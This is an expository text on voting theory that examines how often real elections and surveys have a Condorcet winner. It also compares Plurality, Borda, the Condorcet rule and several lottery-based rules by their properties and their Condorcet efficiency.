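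In this counterexample, the population itself has cyclic majorities, since two thirds of potential voters prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c and two thirds prefer c to a. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman proved that, for three alternatives, impartial culture is the worst case once such populations are excluded. The theoretical figures are therefore reassuring only if the actual population does not have cyclic majorities, which has to be checked with data.

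### What ballots and surveys show

Brandt and colleagues cite work by Regenwetter and co-authors, Gehrlein and Lepelley, and Laslier to support the claim that real elections usually have a Condorcet winner. Early evidence was limited because few elections recorded full rankings. In *Approval voting, Borda winners, and Condorcet winners*, Regenwetter and Grofman (1998) had to reconstruct possible rankings for seven elections in which voters had only marked the candidates they approved of, and they found cycles in one of the seven data sets. In *The unexpected empirical consensus among consensus methods*, Regenwetter and colleagues (2007) used better data from four American Psychological Association elections, in which large numbers of members ranked five candidates.

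Van Deemen's 2014 survey of earlier studies found cycles in 25 of 265 elections, or 9.4 percent. The rate for elections in general is probably lower because, as Gehrlein and Lepelley pointed out in 2011, researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle than one without.

Complete sets of ballots avoid this problem. Todd and Volić examined nearly 2,000 public and professional elections, along with polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote.

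| Elections | Number | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

Excluding online polls, 16 of the 1,936 elections (0.8 percent) had no Condorcet winner. The American set includes 28 elections of the American Psychological Association, all of which had a Condorcet winner. The two American elections without a Condorcet winner were a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis and a 2022 school board race in Oakland.

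Voters' ballots may not reflect what they wanted, and many voters rank only some of the candidates. Surveys offer a partial check. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used post-election surveys of 424,413 respondents from 253 national elections in 59 countries. They took respondents' ratings of parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like and converted them into rankings that allow ties. They found no cycle that prevented a winner in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. They found one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011, but it disappeared when they weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups.

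They also resampled each survey 10,000 times to see whether the result could be due to who happened to answer. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, no resample produced a cycle. Lachat and Laslier converted ratings in the same way in a 2024 study and also found almost no cycles among parties.

However, Barbaro and Kurella report that a 2025 study of 196 parliamentary elections by Desai and Kalandrakis found that the vast majority had no party that was a strict Condorcet winner, although every election had at least one weak winner. A profile with only a weak winner lies outside the Condorcet domain, so most of these elections do too. The evidence that strict winners are the norm is much stronger for elections of individual candidates, where there are actual ranked ballots.

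### Committees, legislatures and long lists

The online polls suggest that these figures may not apply to every kind of vote. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options, while the American elections averaged 70,794 voters and five candidates. The number of votes seems to make a large difference. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, found a Condorcet winner in 83 percent of the non-political polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8 percent of those with at least 300.

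Small committees with an even number of members often have ties. Also, if one alternative has a slight lead in the population from which voters are drawn, that lead may not show up when only five or seven people vote. In a large electorate, the same lead almost certainly decides the pairwise comparison. This is why the probability of a Condorcet winner rises with the number of voters in the Mallows model, even though it falls under impartial culture, where no alternative has a lead in the population.

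A Condorcet winner is less likely when there are many alternatives. Sauermann's example is a group of friends choosing a holiday rental from a large website. For three voters with random rankings of m alternatives, the probability of a Condorcet winner is approximately 2.78/√m when m is large. This is about a quarter with 100 alternatives and 9 percent with 1,000. Real friends are more likely to have a Condorcet winner because some rentals are plainly nicer than others, which makes their rankings more similar.

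How often a Condorcet winner exists depends on what the alternatives are, as well as how many there are. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers many kinds of real rankings, including votes and sports results. Of its elections, 86 percent have a strict Condorcet winner and another 8 percent have only weak ones. For rankings of cities, the shares are 37 and 28 percent. Voters in a national election can often place the parties on a single line from left to right, which makes a Condorcet winner more likely, but there may be no such common line for cities.

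Legislatures also differ in that their members can write new alternatives. Suppose three members must divide a budget by majority vote, and each wants as much as possible for their own district. In any division, at least one member gets a share, and the other two can propose to keep their own shares and split that one between them. Every division therefore loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner. The same can happen with policies that involve several issues. A member who expects to lose has a reason to look for an amendment that creates a cycle, and whoever controls the order of votes may then control the result.

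Harrison-Trainor lists several reported cases, including amendments to the US Agricultural Appropriation Act of 1953 and decisions in the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments. The evidence is less direct than for elections because legislators vote on a few pairs of proposals and do not submit rankings, so researchers must infer the rest of their preferences. The political scientist William Riker argued that cycles were common in politics, but Gerry Mackie replied in 2003 that Riker's historical examples depended on mistaken assumptions about what the people involved wanted.

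### When a winner is likely but not guaranteed

Even where Condorcet winners are very common, an election authority cannot guarantee one. The Minneapolis race had none, because Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. The city still had to fill the seat, so a voting rule used in real elections must specify what to do when there is no Condorcet winner.

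The objection is stronger for strategyproofness, which concerns the ballots voters could cast as well as those they do cast. With three voters and three alternatives, some voter could create a cycle by changing their ballot in 144 of the 204 profiles that have a Condorcet winner. Strategyproofness that holds only when the reported profile still has a Condorcet winner therefore gives limited protection in so small a group.

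A single voter is much less likely to be able to remove the Condorcet winner in a large electorate. Changing one ballot changes any margin by at most 2, so if n is odd and the Condorcet winner's smallest margin is 3 or more, no single voter can remove the winner. Margins of 1 are rare among thousands of voters. An organised group could still remove the winner, and the group would not have to be large in a race as close as the one in Minneapolis.

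Defenders of the restriction can also reply that its theorems are conditional. The theorems establish which rules are strategyproof when both the true and the reported profile have a Condorcet winner, and they remain true however often that condition fails. The frequency data indicate how much of real voting the theorems describe. They seem to describe nearly all mass elections with a few candidates, but could describe a good deal less of the voting in legislatures and small committees.

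## Plurality, Borda and the Condorcet rule as lotteries

Considering only profiles with a Condorcet winner does not settle which voting rule to use. On the 19-voter profile from the first section, Plurality, Borda and the Condorcet rule elect three different alternatives. All three are social decision schemes, so we can compare them with rules that use chance at almost every profile.

The profile has 3 voters with the ranking abc, 4 with acb, 2 with bac, 4 with bca and 6 with cba. The table shows how each alternative does.

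| Alternative | First places | Second places | Last places | Borda score | Pairwise wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| b | 6 | 9 | 4 | 21 | 1 |
| c | 6 | 8 | 5 | 20 | 2 |

### Three rules, three winners

Plurality gives probability 1 to the alternative with the most first places, so it elects a. Borda awards m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second place and so on down to 0 for last place, and gives probability 1 to the alternative with the highest total, which is b. The Condorcet rule gives probability 1 to c, which beats both a and b.

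Alternative a is a Condorcet loser because it loses head to head to both b and c. More than half of the voters rank it last, but it wins under Plurality because the 12 voters who prefer b to a split their first-place votes, six for b and six for c.

The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda criticised Plurality for this in 1784. In his example, which Doi and Nakamura (2026) retell in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, 8 voters rank abc, 7 rank bca and 6 rank cba. Alternative a has the most first places but loses to each of the others by 13 to 8. Borda compared b and c to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third, weaker one. Under his own rule, a gets 16 points, b gets 28 and c gets 19, so the rule elects b, which is also the Condorcet winner.

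Plurality rarely elects the Condorcet loser. Doi and Nakamura cite a calculation by Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes for 101 voters and three alternatives, in which it does so 4.7 percent of the time when there is a Condorcet loser. With three alternatives and an odd number of voters, a profile has a Condorcet loser exactly when it has a Condorcet winner, so the figure applies to the Condorcet domain.

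A scoring rule awards a fixed number of points for each position in a voter's ranking. Borda is the only scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser. Doi and Nakamura prove that, given any two different scoring rules other than Borda, each elects a Condorcet loser at some profile where the other does not. Even a rule whose points are close to Borda's therefore elects a Condorcet loser at some profile where Plurality does not.

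Borda can fail to elect an alternative that a majority of voters rank first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training language models, gives an example with five voters. Three rank abc and two rank bca. The Borda scores are 6 for a, 7 for b and 2 for c, so Borda elects b rather than a, the majority's first choice.

### Breaking ties by lot

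Plurality and Borda can both produce ties, even on the Condorcet domain. If three voters rank abc, bca and cba, all three alternatives tie under plurality with one first place each, although b is the Condorcet winner. If two voters rank abc and one ranks bca, a and b tie under Borda with 4 points each, although a is the Condorcet winner.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, argued that asking whether voters can manipulate a rule that allows ties makes sense only if one also says how to break them. If a lottery breaks the ties, the final outcome is a lottery over alternatives. The usual lottery gives every tied alternative the same probability. Plurality then assigns 1/3 to each alternative in the first example, and Borda assigns 1/2 each to a and b in the second.

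Breaking ties by a fixed order, such as the alphabet, would avoid chance but arbitrarily favour a over b. On the Condorcet domain with three alternatives and an odd number of voters, it is fairer to elect whichever tied alternative beats the others head to head. This method can fail with four alternatives. For example, a, b and c each have one first place in the profile adbc, bdca, cdab. If we rename a as b, b as c and c as a, we get the same three ballots, cast by different voters. Plurality has to elect one of these three alternatives, so it must either use chance or favour some voter or alternative.

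Borda has the same problem with five alternatives and 21 voters. Suppose four voters hold each of the rankings dabce, dbcae and dcabe, and three hold each of abced, bcaed and cabed. A majority ranks d first, so d is the Condorcet winner, but it has 48 points while a, b and c tie on 51.

The Condorcet rule never needs a tie-break on the domain, since the Condorcet winner is unique.

### Choosing in proportion to scores

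We can turn any non-negative score into a lottery by dividing each alternative's score by the total. Each alternative's probability is then proportional to its score, and chance plays a much larger part, even when one alternative has the highest score outright.

On the 19-voter profile, the lottery based on first places selects a with probability 7/19, and b and c with probability 6/19 each. This rule, proportional Plurality, is the same as the uniform random dictatorship, because the probability of drawing a voter whose favourite is a equals the share of voters whose favourite is a. Other random dictatorships draw some voters with higher probability than others, so their lotteries also depend on who cast which ballot.

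Proportional Borda elects each candidate with probability proportional to their Borda score. The 19 voters award 3 points each, or 57 in total, so a, b and c get probabilities 16/57, 21/57 and 20/57. One way to carry this out is to draw a voter at random and elect that voter's favourite with probability 2/3 and their second choice with probability 1/3.

Proportional Copeland gives each alternative a probability proportional to its number of pairwise wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Arthur Copeland proposed ranking alternatives by this score in 1951. In the 19-voter profile, a has no wins, b has one and c has two, so their probabilities are 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

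| Rule | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Borda | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Condorcet rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform random dictatorship | 7/19 | 6/19 | 6/19 |
| Proportional Borda | 16/57 | 21/57 | 20/57 |
| Proportional Copeland | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Proportional Borda and proportional Copeland can both be run by first drawing two alternatives at random. Under proportional Copeland, all the voters then decide between the two by majority vote, with a coin toss if they tie. Under proportional Borda, a single randomly drawn voter decides. In the 19-voter profile, for example, the pairs {a, b} and {b, c} are each drawn with probability 1/3. Under proportional Borda, the random voter picks b from the first pair with probability 12/19 and from the second with probability 9/19, so b wins with probability (12 + 9)/57 = 21/57, as before.

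Under proportional Copeland, a Condorcet winner wins exactly when it is one of the two alternatives in the draw. It therefore gets probability 2/m at every profile in the domain, whether its majorities are narrow or unanimous. This is 2/3 with three alternatives but only 1/5 with ten. A Condorcet loser always gets probability 0.

The three proportional rules use different information from the ballots. Proportional Copeland uses only the result of each pairwise comparison, while proportional Borda uses the margins. The uniform random dictatorship uses the number of first places each alternative has, which the margins do not determine. Changing two ballots in the 19-voter profile, as in the first section, keeps every margin the same but gives six first places to a and seven to b. The lotteries of proportional Borda and proportional Copeland therefore stay the same, but the uniform random dictatorship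 now selects a with probability 6/19 and b with probability 7/19.

Barberà (1979), in *Majority and positional voting in a probabilistic framework*, studied the general families to which proportional Borda and proportional Copeland belong. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, note that several later authors rediscovered both rules, apparently without knowing of this work.

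In *Probabilistic Borda rule voting*, the economist Jac Heckelman (2003) argues that choosing an alternative with probability proportional to its Borda score removes the incentive to vote strategically and prevents a majority coalition from always getting its way. Heckelman also concedes that this lottery can elect a Condorcet loser and gives people a reason to nominate extra alternatives. In the 19-voter profile, it elects the Condorcet loser with probability 16/57.

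The five-voter example above shows how much a nomination can change the lottery. With only a and b on the ballot, three voters prefer a and two prefer b, so a wins with probability 3/5 under proportional Borda. Adding c just below b on every ballot produces the rankings abc and bca, and a's probability falls to 6/15, or 2/5. The probability of b rises from 2/5 to 7/15, so b's supporters gain by nominating c even though every voter prefers b to c. Under the uniform random dictatorship, a's probability stays at 3/5 because no voter ranks c first.

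Whether weakening majority coalitions is an advantage depends on the argument for the Condorcet winner in the previous section. Someone who thinks the majority should prevail in each pairwise choice will object to any rule that gives a Condorcet loser a real chance, but others who worry that a narrow majority can win every time may accept that chance to give minorities some influence.

### Maximal lotteries

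A maximal lottery is a lottery that no other lottery beats on average in pairwise comparisons. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) credit the rule to Fishburn in 1984 and an earlier version to Kreweras in 1965.

To compare two lotteries p and q, draw an alternative x from p and, independently, an alternative y from q. The expected majority margin of x over y is the sum of p(x)q(y)g(x,y) over all pairs. The lottery p is maximal if this sum is at least zero for every q. It is enough to check each lottery q that elects a single alternative for certain, because every other lottery is a weighted average of these. So p is maximal if, for every alternative y,

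Σ p(x)g(x,y) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all alternatives x and g(y,y) = 0.

Maximal lotteries can equivalently be defined as the optimal randomized strategies in a two-player game. Each player names an alternative at the same time, and the player whose alternative wins the pairwise comparison collects the margin from the other. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that every profile has at least one maximal lottery.

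On the Condorcet domain, the only maximal lottery is the one that elects the Condorcet winner with certainty. If x is the Condorcet winner, electing x with certainty is maximal because g(x,y) is never negative. Now let p be any lottery that gives some probability to other alternatives. Every alternative z other than x loses to x, so g(z,x) is negative, and p(z) is positive for at least one such z. The sum of p(z)g(z,x) over all z is therefore negative, so p is not maximal.

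In the 19-voter profile, for example, a and b each lose to c by one vote. A lottery p therefore has an expected margin of −p(a) − p(b) against c. This is at least zero only if p(a) and p(b) are both zero, so c has to win with probability 1.

The proof works whether the number of voters is even or odd, and it depends only on which alternative wins each comparison. Kreweras's version, which ignores the size of the margins, therefore gives the same result on the domain. So does a variant that Brandl and Brandt discuss, which cubes each margin. These rules can differ only at profiles without a Condorcet winner, where maximal lotteries often leave the choice to chance.

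*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) quotes Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who wondered whether maximal lotteries rely too heavily on chance to be as acceptable to society as other rules based on majorities. That worry doesn't apply on the Condorcet domain, because every maximal lottery there selects one alternative with certainty.

### A Condorcet winner scores above the Borda average

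Borda need not elect the Condorcet winner, but the Condorcet winner's Borda score is always strictly above the average. To see why, recall that an alternative earns one Borda point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Since n voters compare x with y, the number who prefer x is (n + g(x,y))/2. Adding this up over the m − 1 rivals gives

Borda score of x = n(m − 1)/2 + (sum of x's margins)/2.

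The first term is the average score. Each ballot awards m(m − 1)/2 points in total, so n ballots award nm(m − 1)/2, and dividing by m gives n(m − 1)/2. The second term is positive for a Condorcet winner because all its margins are positive.

In the 19-voter profile, the average Borda score is 19, and each candidate's score is 19 plus half the sum of its margins. The margins of a are −5 and −1, so its score is 19 − 3 = 16. The margins of b are 5 and −1, so its score is 19 + 2 = 21. The margins of c are 1 and 1, so its score is 19 + 1 = 20. Although c beats b, b has the higher score because it beats a by a larger margin than c does.

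A Condorcet loser has only negative margins, so its Borda score is below average and some other alternative scores higher. Lahiri (2023) uses this comparison with the average to prove that Borda never elects a Condorcet loser, in *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules*.

The same fact explains why two rules based on Borda scores elect every Condorcet winner. Nanson's rule (1882) repeatedly removes the alternatives with below-average scores and recomputes the scores of the rest. Baldwin's rule (1926) removes only the lowest-scoring alternative at each step. *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* (2011) points out that neither rule can remove a Condorcet winner, because its score is never below average. In the 19-voter profile, both rules remove a first, and c then beats b by 10 to 9.

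Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, report that the University of Melbourne and the city of Marquette, Michigan, have used rules of this kind. Marquette abandoned its system in 1933 because the count was complicated. On the Condorcet domain, these rules always have the same winner as the Condorcet rule, which uses only the pairwise results.

The formula also gives the smallest probability that a Condorcet winner can get under proportional Borda. When n is odd, each of the winner's m − 1 margins is at least 1, so its score is at least (m − 1)/2 above average. Dividing this score by the total number of points gives a probability of at least 1/m + 1/(mn). When n is even, each margin is at least 2 and the bound is 1/m + 2/(mn). Brandt, Lederer and Romen give the same bounds. With 19 voters and three alternatives, the bound is 1/3 + 1/57 = 20/57, which is the probability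 c gets in the 19-voter profile.

In a large electorate, then, proportional Borda may give a Condorcet winner a probability barely above 1/m, which is what it would get if we drew an alternative uniformly at random. This happens only when the winner's margins are narrow. If all voters rank the Condorcet winner first, its probability is 2/m, the highest that proportional Borda can give.

### How few first places a Condorcet winner can have

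If x is the Condorcet winner among three alternatives x, y and z, at least one voter ranks x first. More than half of the voters prefer x to y, and more than half prefer x to z. These two groups must overlap, so at least one voter prefers x to both y and z.

An alternative can be the Condorcet winner even if only one voter ranks it first. Suppose 9 voters rank abc, 9 rank cba and 1 ranks bac. Then b beats each of the others by 10 to 9, but the uniform random dictatorship gives b probability 1/19 and gives a and c 9/19 each.

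With four alternatives, a Condorcet winner may have no first places, as an example in the first section showed. Another example is three voters with the rankings bacd, cabd and dabc. Alternative a is everyone's second choice and beats each rival by 2 to 1. The argument for three alternatives no longer works because a now needs three majorities, which need not have a voter in common.

| Rule | a | b | c | d |
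|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Borda | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality with random tie-break | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Uniform random dictatorship | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Proportional Borda | 6/18 | 5/18 | 4/18 | 3/18 |
| Proportional Copeland | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |

Every random dictatorship assigns probability 0 to *a* here, however it weights the voters, because no voter ranks *a* first. Similar profiles exist for every larger odd number of voters, because *a* is the Condorcet winner whenever every voter ranks it second and no rival has more than half of the first places.

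### How the rules compare

A rule is anonymous if the lottery stays the same when voters trade ballots. It is neutral if renaming the alternatives on every ballot renames them in the lottery in the same way. Trading ballots or renaming alternatives cannot take a profile out of the Condorcet domain. A rule satisfies non-imposition if each alternative wins with probability 1 at some profile.

The fourth property is ex post efficiency. An alternative y is Pareto-dominated if there is some x that every voter prefers to y. A rule is ex post efficient if it always gives Pareto-dominated alternatives probability 0.

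The table is for three or more alternatives on the Condorcet domain.

| Rule | Anonymous | Neutral | Non-imposing | Ex post efficient | When it uses chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality with random tie-break | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for ties |
| Borda with random tie-break | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for ties |
| Condorcet rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Never |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Never |
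| Uniform random dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whenever favourites differ |
| Proportional Borda | Yes | Yes | No | No | Always |
| Proportional Copeland | Yes | Yes | No | No | Always |

A random dictatorship with unequal weights fails anonymity but satisfies the other three properties. If one voter has all the weight, it is an ordinary dictatorship and involves no chance.

The first five rules in the table are non-imposing because they elect an alternative for certain when every voter ranks it first. They are also ex post efficient. If every voter prefers x to y, then y has no first places, so neither Plurality nor a random dictatorship can elect it. Under Borda, y cannot win because x gets at least one more point than y from every ballot. Under the Condorcet rule and maximal lotteries, y cannot win because it loses to x.

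Even when all voters agree, proportional Borda and proportional Copeland can choose an alternative that everyone ranks below another. If every ballot is abc, both rules choose a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3. Brandt, Lederer and Romen show that, with m alternatives, each rule can give a Pareto-dominated alternative a probability as high as 2(m − 2)/(m(m − 1)). This is 1/3 for three or four alternatives and about 18 percent for ten.

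Neither rule ever gives any alternative a probability above 2/m, so both fail non-imposition. They therefore fall outside the theorem that, for odd n, every strategyproof and non-imposing rule on the Condorcet domain is a mixture of dictatorships and the Condorcet rule. Plurality and Borda have all four properties in the table, but voters can manipulate both even when every profile has a Condorcet winner.

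## How often Plurality and Borda elect the Condorcet winner

Plurality and Borda both miss the Condorcet winner on the 19-voter profile, but a single profile is no guide to how often that happens. The usual measure is Condorcet efficiency, the probability that a rule elects the Condorcet winner, given that one exists:

efficiency = P(a Condorcet winner exists and the rule elects it) / P(a Condorcet winner exists).

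Efficiency is defined only on the Condorcet domain, where a Condorcet winner exists, so it does not measure how well a rule handles cycles. The Condorcet rule has an efficiency of 100 percent under any model of how people vote. For most other rules, efficiency depends on how likely the model makes each profile.

For a rule that uses chance, efficiency is the average probability that it elects the Condorcet winner. Proportional Copeland elects the Condorcet winner with probability 2/m on every profile that has one, so its efficiency is 2/m under any model.

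### An exact count for three voters

With three voters and three alternatives, the domain has 204 profiles. Suppose they are all equally likely.

In 168 of the 204 profiles that have a Condorcet winner, at least two of the three voters share a favourite, which is both the Condorcet winner and the Plurality winner. In the other 36, each alternative has one first place, so the Plurality tie is broken by lot and the Condorcet winner is elected a third of the time. Plurality's efficiency is therefore (168 + 12)/204, or 88.2 percent.

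Borda elects the Condorcet winner in all 36 of those profiles, because two voters rank that alternative second and it gets 4 points, more than either rival. Borda can fail only in 18 of the 168 profiles with a shared favourite. In these, two voters have the same ranking, such as abc, and the third has bca, so a and b tie on 4 points. Borda fails to elect the Condorcet winner in half of these on average, so its efficiency is (204 − 9)/204, or 95.6 percent.

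### Large electorates

Plurality and Borda both do worse when there are many voters. *The Significant Impact of Abstentions on Election Outcomes* (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 2018) gives the limits for three alternatives as the number of voters grows, under two models. Voters are independent under impartial culture, and correlated under impartial anonymous culture, which makes every list of vote counts equally likely. Negative Plurality gives a point to every alternative except the voter's last choice. The runoff eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, then holds a majority vote between the other two.

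| Rule | Independent voters | Correlated voters |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 75.7% | 88.1% |
| Negative Plurality | 75.7% | 63.0% |
| Borda | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Plurality with a runoff | 96.3% | 96.9% |

The figures for independent voters come from work by Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn in the late 1970s. With three alternatives, a scoring rule gives 1 point for a first place, s for a second and 0 for a last. Alternative a is both the Condorcet winner and the rule's winner if its majority margins over b and c and its point leads over them are all positive. With many voters, these four numbers behave like correlated normal variables. The efficiency is three times the probability that all four are positive, divided by 0.912, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists.

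The correlation between a's margin over b and its lead over b in points is

√(2 / (3(1 − s + s²))).

When all rankings are equally likely, the correlation between the difference in the scores of a and b and the majority margin between them is 0.816 for Plurality (s = 0) and 0.943 for Borda (s = 1/2), the highest value for any s. Plurality does worse because it does not count how the third of voters who rank c first compare a with b. Borda counts every voter's comparison of a with b, although it gives the comparison double weight when c lies between them.

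Under impartial culture, large electorates split almost evenly among the six rankings, so most contests are very close and a rule can easily miss the Condorcet winner. Impartial anonymous culture produces more lopsided electorates, in which one alternative often has a large share of the first places. This lopsidedness helps Plurality a great deal but hurts Negative Plurality, because a large bloc of abc voters gives a and b the same number of points.

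The shares of voters with each of the six rankings add up to 1, so they define a point in a five-dimensional region. The model for correlated voters makes every point in this region equally likely. Each requirement, such as "a beats b", cuts off part of the region, so Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*, compute efficiency as a ratio of volumes. The exact values are 119/135 for Plurality, 41/45 for Borda and 17/27 for Negative Plurality.

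Borda is the most efficient scoring rule in the limit for independent voters, but not for correlated ones. In *Which Scoring Rule Maximizes Condorcet Efficiency?*, Cervone, Gehrlein and Zwicker proved that the best rule for correlated voters gives about 0.372 points for a second place, contradicting a result published in 1992. By their formula, this rule's efficiency is 92.5 percent, slightly higher than Borda's. Borda is still the best scoring rule in the correlated model for ranking any two alternatives in the same order as the majority.

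All these figures assume that everyone votes. Gehrlein and Lepelley also measure how often a rule elects the whole electorate's Condorcet winner when some people abstain. At 40 percent turnout, Borda's efficiency falls to 60.7 percent with independent voters and 56.0 percent with correlated ones. The Condorcet winner among those who vote is also the whole electorate's only 57.4 percent of the time with independent voters and 53.6 percent with correlated ones, partly because those who vote may have no Condorcet winner. Both models probably overstate the effect of abstention. With independent voters, contests are so close that random abstentions can easily change the result, and with correlated voters, the people who vote can differ greatly from those who don't.

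### A profile that defeats every scoring rule

No scoring rule reaches 100 percent efficiency in these models, because on some profiles, such as the 11-voter profile below, every scoring rule fails to elect the Condorcet winner.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | abc |
| 2 | bac |
| 3 | bca |
| 2 | cab |

Alternative a beats b by 6 to 5 and c by 6 to 5, so a is the Condorcet winner. With 1 point for a first place, s for a second and 0 for a last, the scores are:

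- a: 4 + 4s
- b: 5 + 4s
- c: 2 + 3s

Since s lies between 0 and 1, b wins under every scoring rule, always one point ahead of a. Both have four second places, so changing the value of a second place doesn't change the gap between them.

The example extends to more alternatives if every voter ranks the extra ones at the bottom. Then b leads a by the difference between the points for first and third place. If a rule gives both places the same points, a and b tie.

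Profiles on which every scoring rule misses the Condorcet winner are uncommon in the model with correlated voters. Wilson and Pritchard find that Plurality and Borda together elect the Condorcet winner 81.8 percent of the time. Given how often each rule elects it separately, both miss it only 2.6 percent of the time. Since both are scoring rules, all scoring rules miss it at most 2.6 percent of the time.

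On the 11-voter profile, a runoff eliminates c and then elects a, which beats b by 6 to 5. A Condorcet winner that reaches the final round always wins it, so with three alternatives a runoff can fail to elect the Condorcet winner only if that alternative has the fewest first places, as *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) points out.

### Voters and candidates in a space of opinions

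The runoff's advantage depends on the model. In *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, Merrill (1984) simulated elections in which voters prefer the candidates whose opinions are closest to their own. Merrill varied the numbers of voters, candidates and issues, and how widely the candidates' opinions were spread compared with the voters'. Borda performed well and Plurality poorly, with runoff methods generally in between.

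The website Accurate Democracy gives figures from a similar 1978 study by Chamberlin and Cohen. The table shows the efficiencies for 1,000 voters, four candidates and four issues, with impartial culture for comparison.

| Rule | Impartial culture | Candidates close together | Medium spread | Candidates far apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 89% | 85% | 86% | 97% |
| Instant runoff | 92% | 32% | 60% | 84% |
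| Plurality | 69% | 27% | 33% | 70% |

When the four candidates are close together, Plurality elects the Condorcet winner barely more often than a random draw would. The Condorcet winner tends to be near the centre of opinion, where rivals on every side take first-place votes from that candidate. Instant runoff may eliminate the Condorcet winner early for the same reason. Borda does much better because a central candidate still gets many second places.

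### Electing the Condorcet loser

A rule that misses the Condorcet winner may still elect a reasonable alternative, but some rules can elect the Condorcet loser. When there is a Condorcet loser, Plurality elects it with a limiting probability of 3.7 percent if voters are independent and 3.0 percent if they are correlated, according to Gehrlein and Lepelley. A runoff never elects the Condorcet loser, because it would lose the final round to any opponent.

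Borda is the only scoring rule that never elects the Condorcet loser. Calculations by Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes for 101 voters, which Doi and Nakamura reproduce, suggest that scoring rules close to Borda almost never elect it either.

| Points for a second place | Elects the Condorcet loser |
|---|---|
| 0 (Plurality) | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 (Borda) | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.1% |
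| 0.8 | 1.4% |
| 1 (Negative Plurality) | 4.5% |

These are averages, and the pattern doesn't hold for every profile. Doi and Nakamura's theorem means that a rule close to Borda can elect a Condorcet loser on a profile where a rule farther from Borda does not.

Their proof uses profiles like this one. Ten voters rank bac, ten rank cab and one ranks bca. Alternative a loses to both b and c by 11 to 10, so it is the Condorcet loser, while b is the Condorcet winner. Plurality elects b, which has 11 first places. A rule that gives 0.6 points for a second place elects a, which has 12 points against 11 for b and 10.6 for c. With 100 voters in each of the two large groups, even 0.51 points for a second place is enough to elect a.

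Someone choosing a scoring rule for repeated use can still prefer one close to Borda, because it elects Condorcet losers less often.

### What real ballots show

Instant runoff has rarely failed to elect the Condorcet winner in American elections. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected 182 elections in which no candidate had a majority of first places. Of the 181 with a Condorcet winner, instant runoff elected someone else in two (1.1 percent): the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, and Alaska's August 2022 special election. The rate for all elections must be lower, because instant runoff always elects a candidate with a majority of first places, who is also the Condorcet winner.

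In Burlington, three candidates remained after the first eliminations. Kurt Wright had 3,297 first places, Bob Kiss had 2,982 and Andy Montroll had 2,554. The ballots give these pairwise totals:

| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| Montroll against Kiss | 4,067 to 3,477 |
| Montroll against Wright | 4,597 to 3,668 |
| Kiss against Wright | 4,314 to 4,064 |

In the Burlington election, Montroll was the Condorcet winner, but Plurality would have elected Wright, who lost head-to-head to both Montroll and Kiss. Instant runoff eliminated Montroll because he had the fewest first places of the three, and Kiss then beat Wright. Montroll's 4,067 votes against Kiss came from 2,554 voters who ranked Montroll first and 1,513 who ranked Wright first and Montroll second.

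Failures to elect the Condorcet winner are more common in a larger collection of 1,171 elections, most of them for several seats. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) compares the Condorcet winners of these elections with the winners under instant runoff, and also recounts the ballots as if voters could rank only a limited number of candidates. Of the 1,158 elections with a Condorcet winner, instant runoff failed to elect that candidate in 59 (5.1 percent) when voters could rank everyone. In 52 of those, it failed no matter how many candidates voters could rank.

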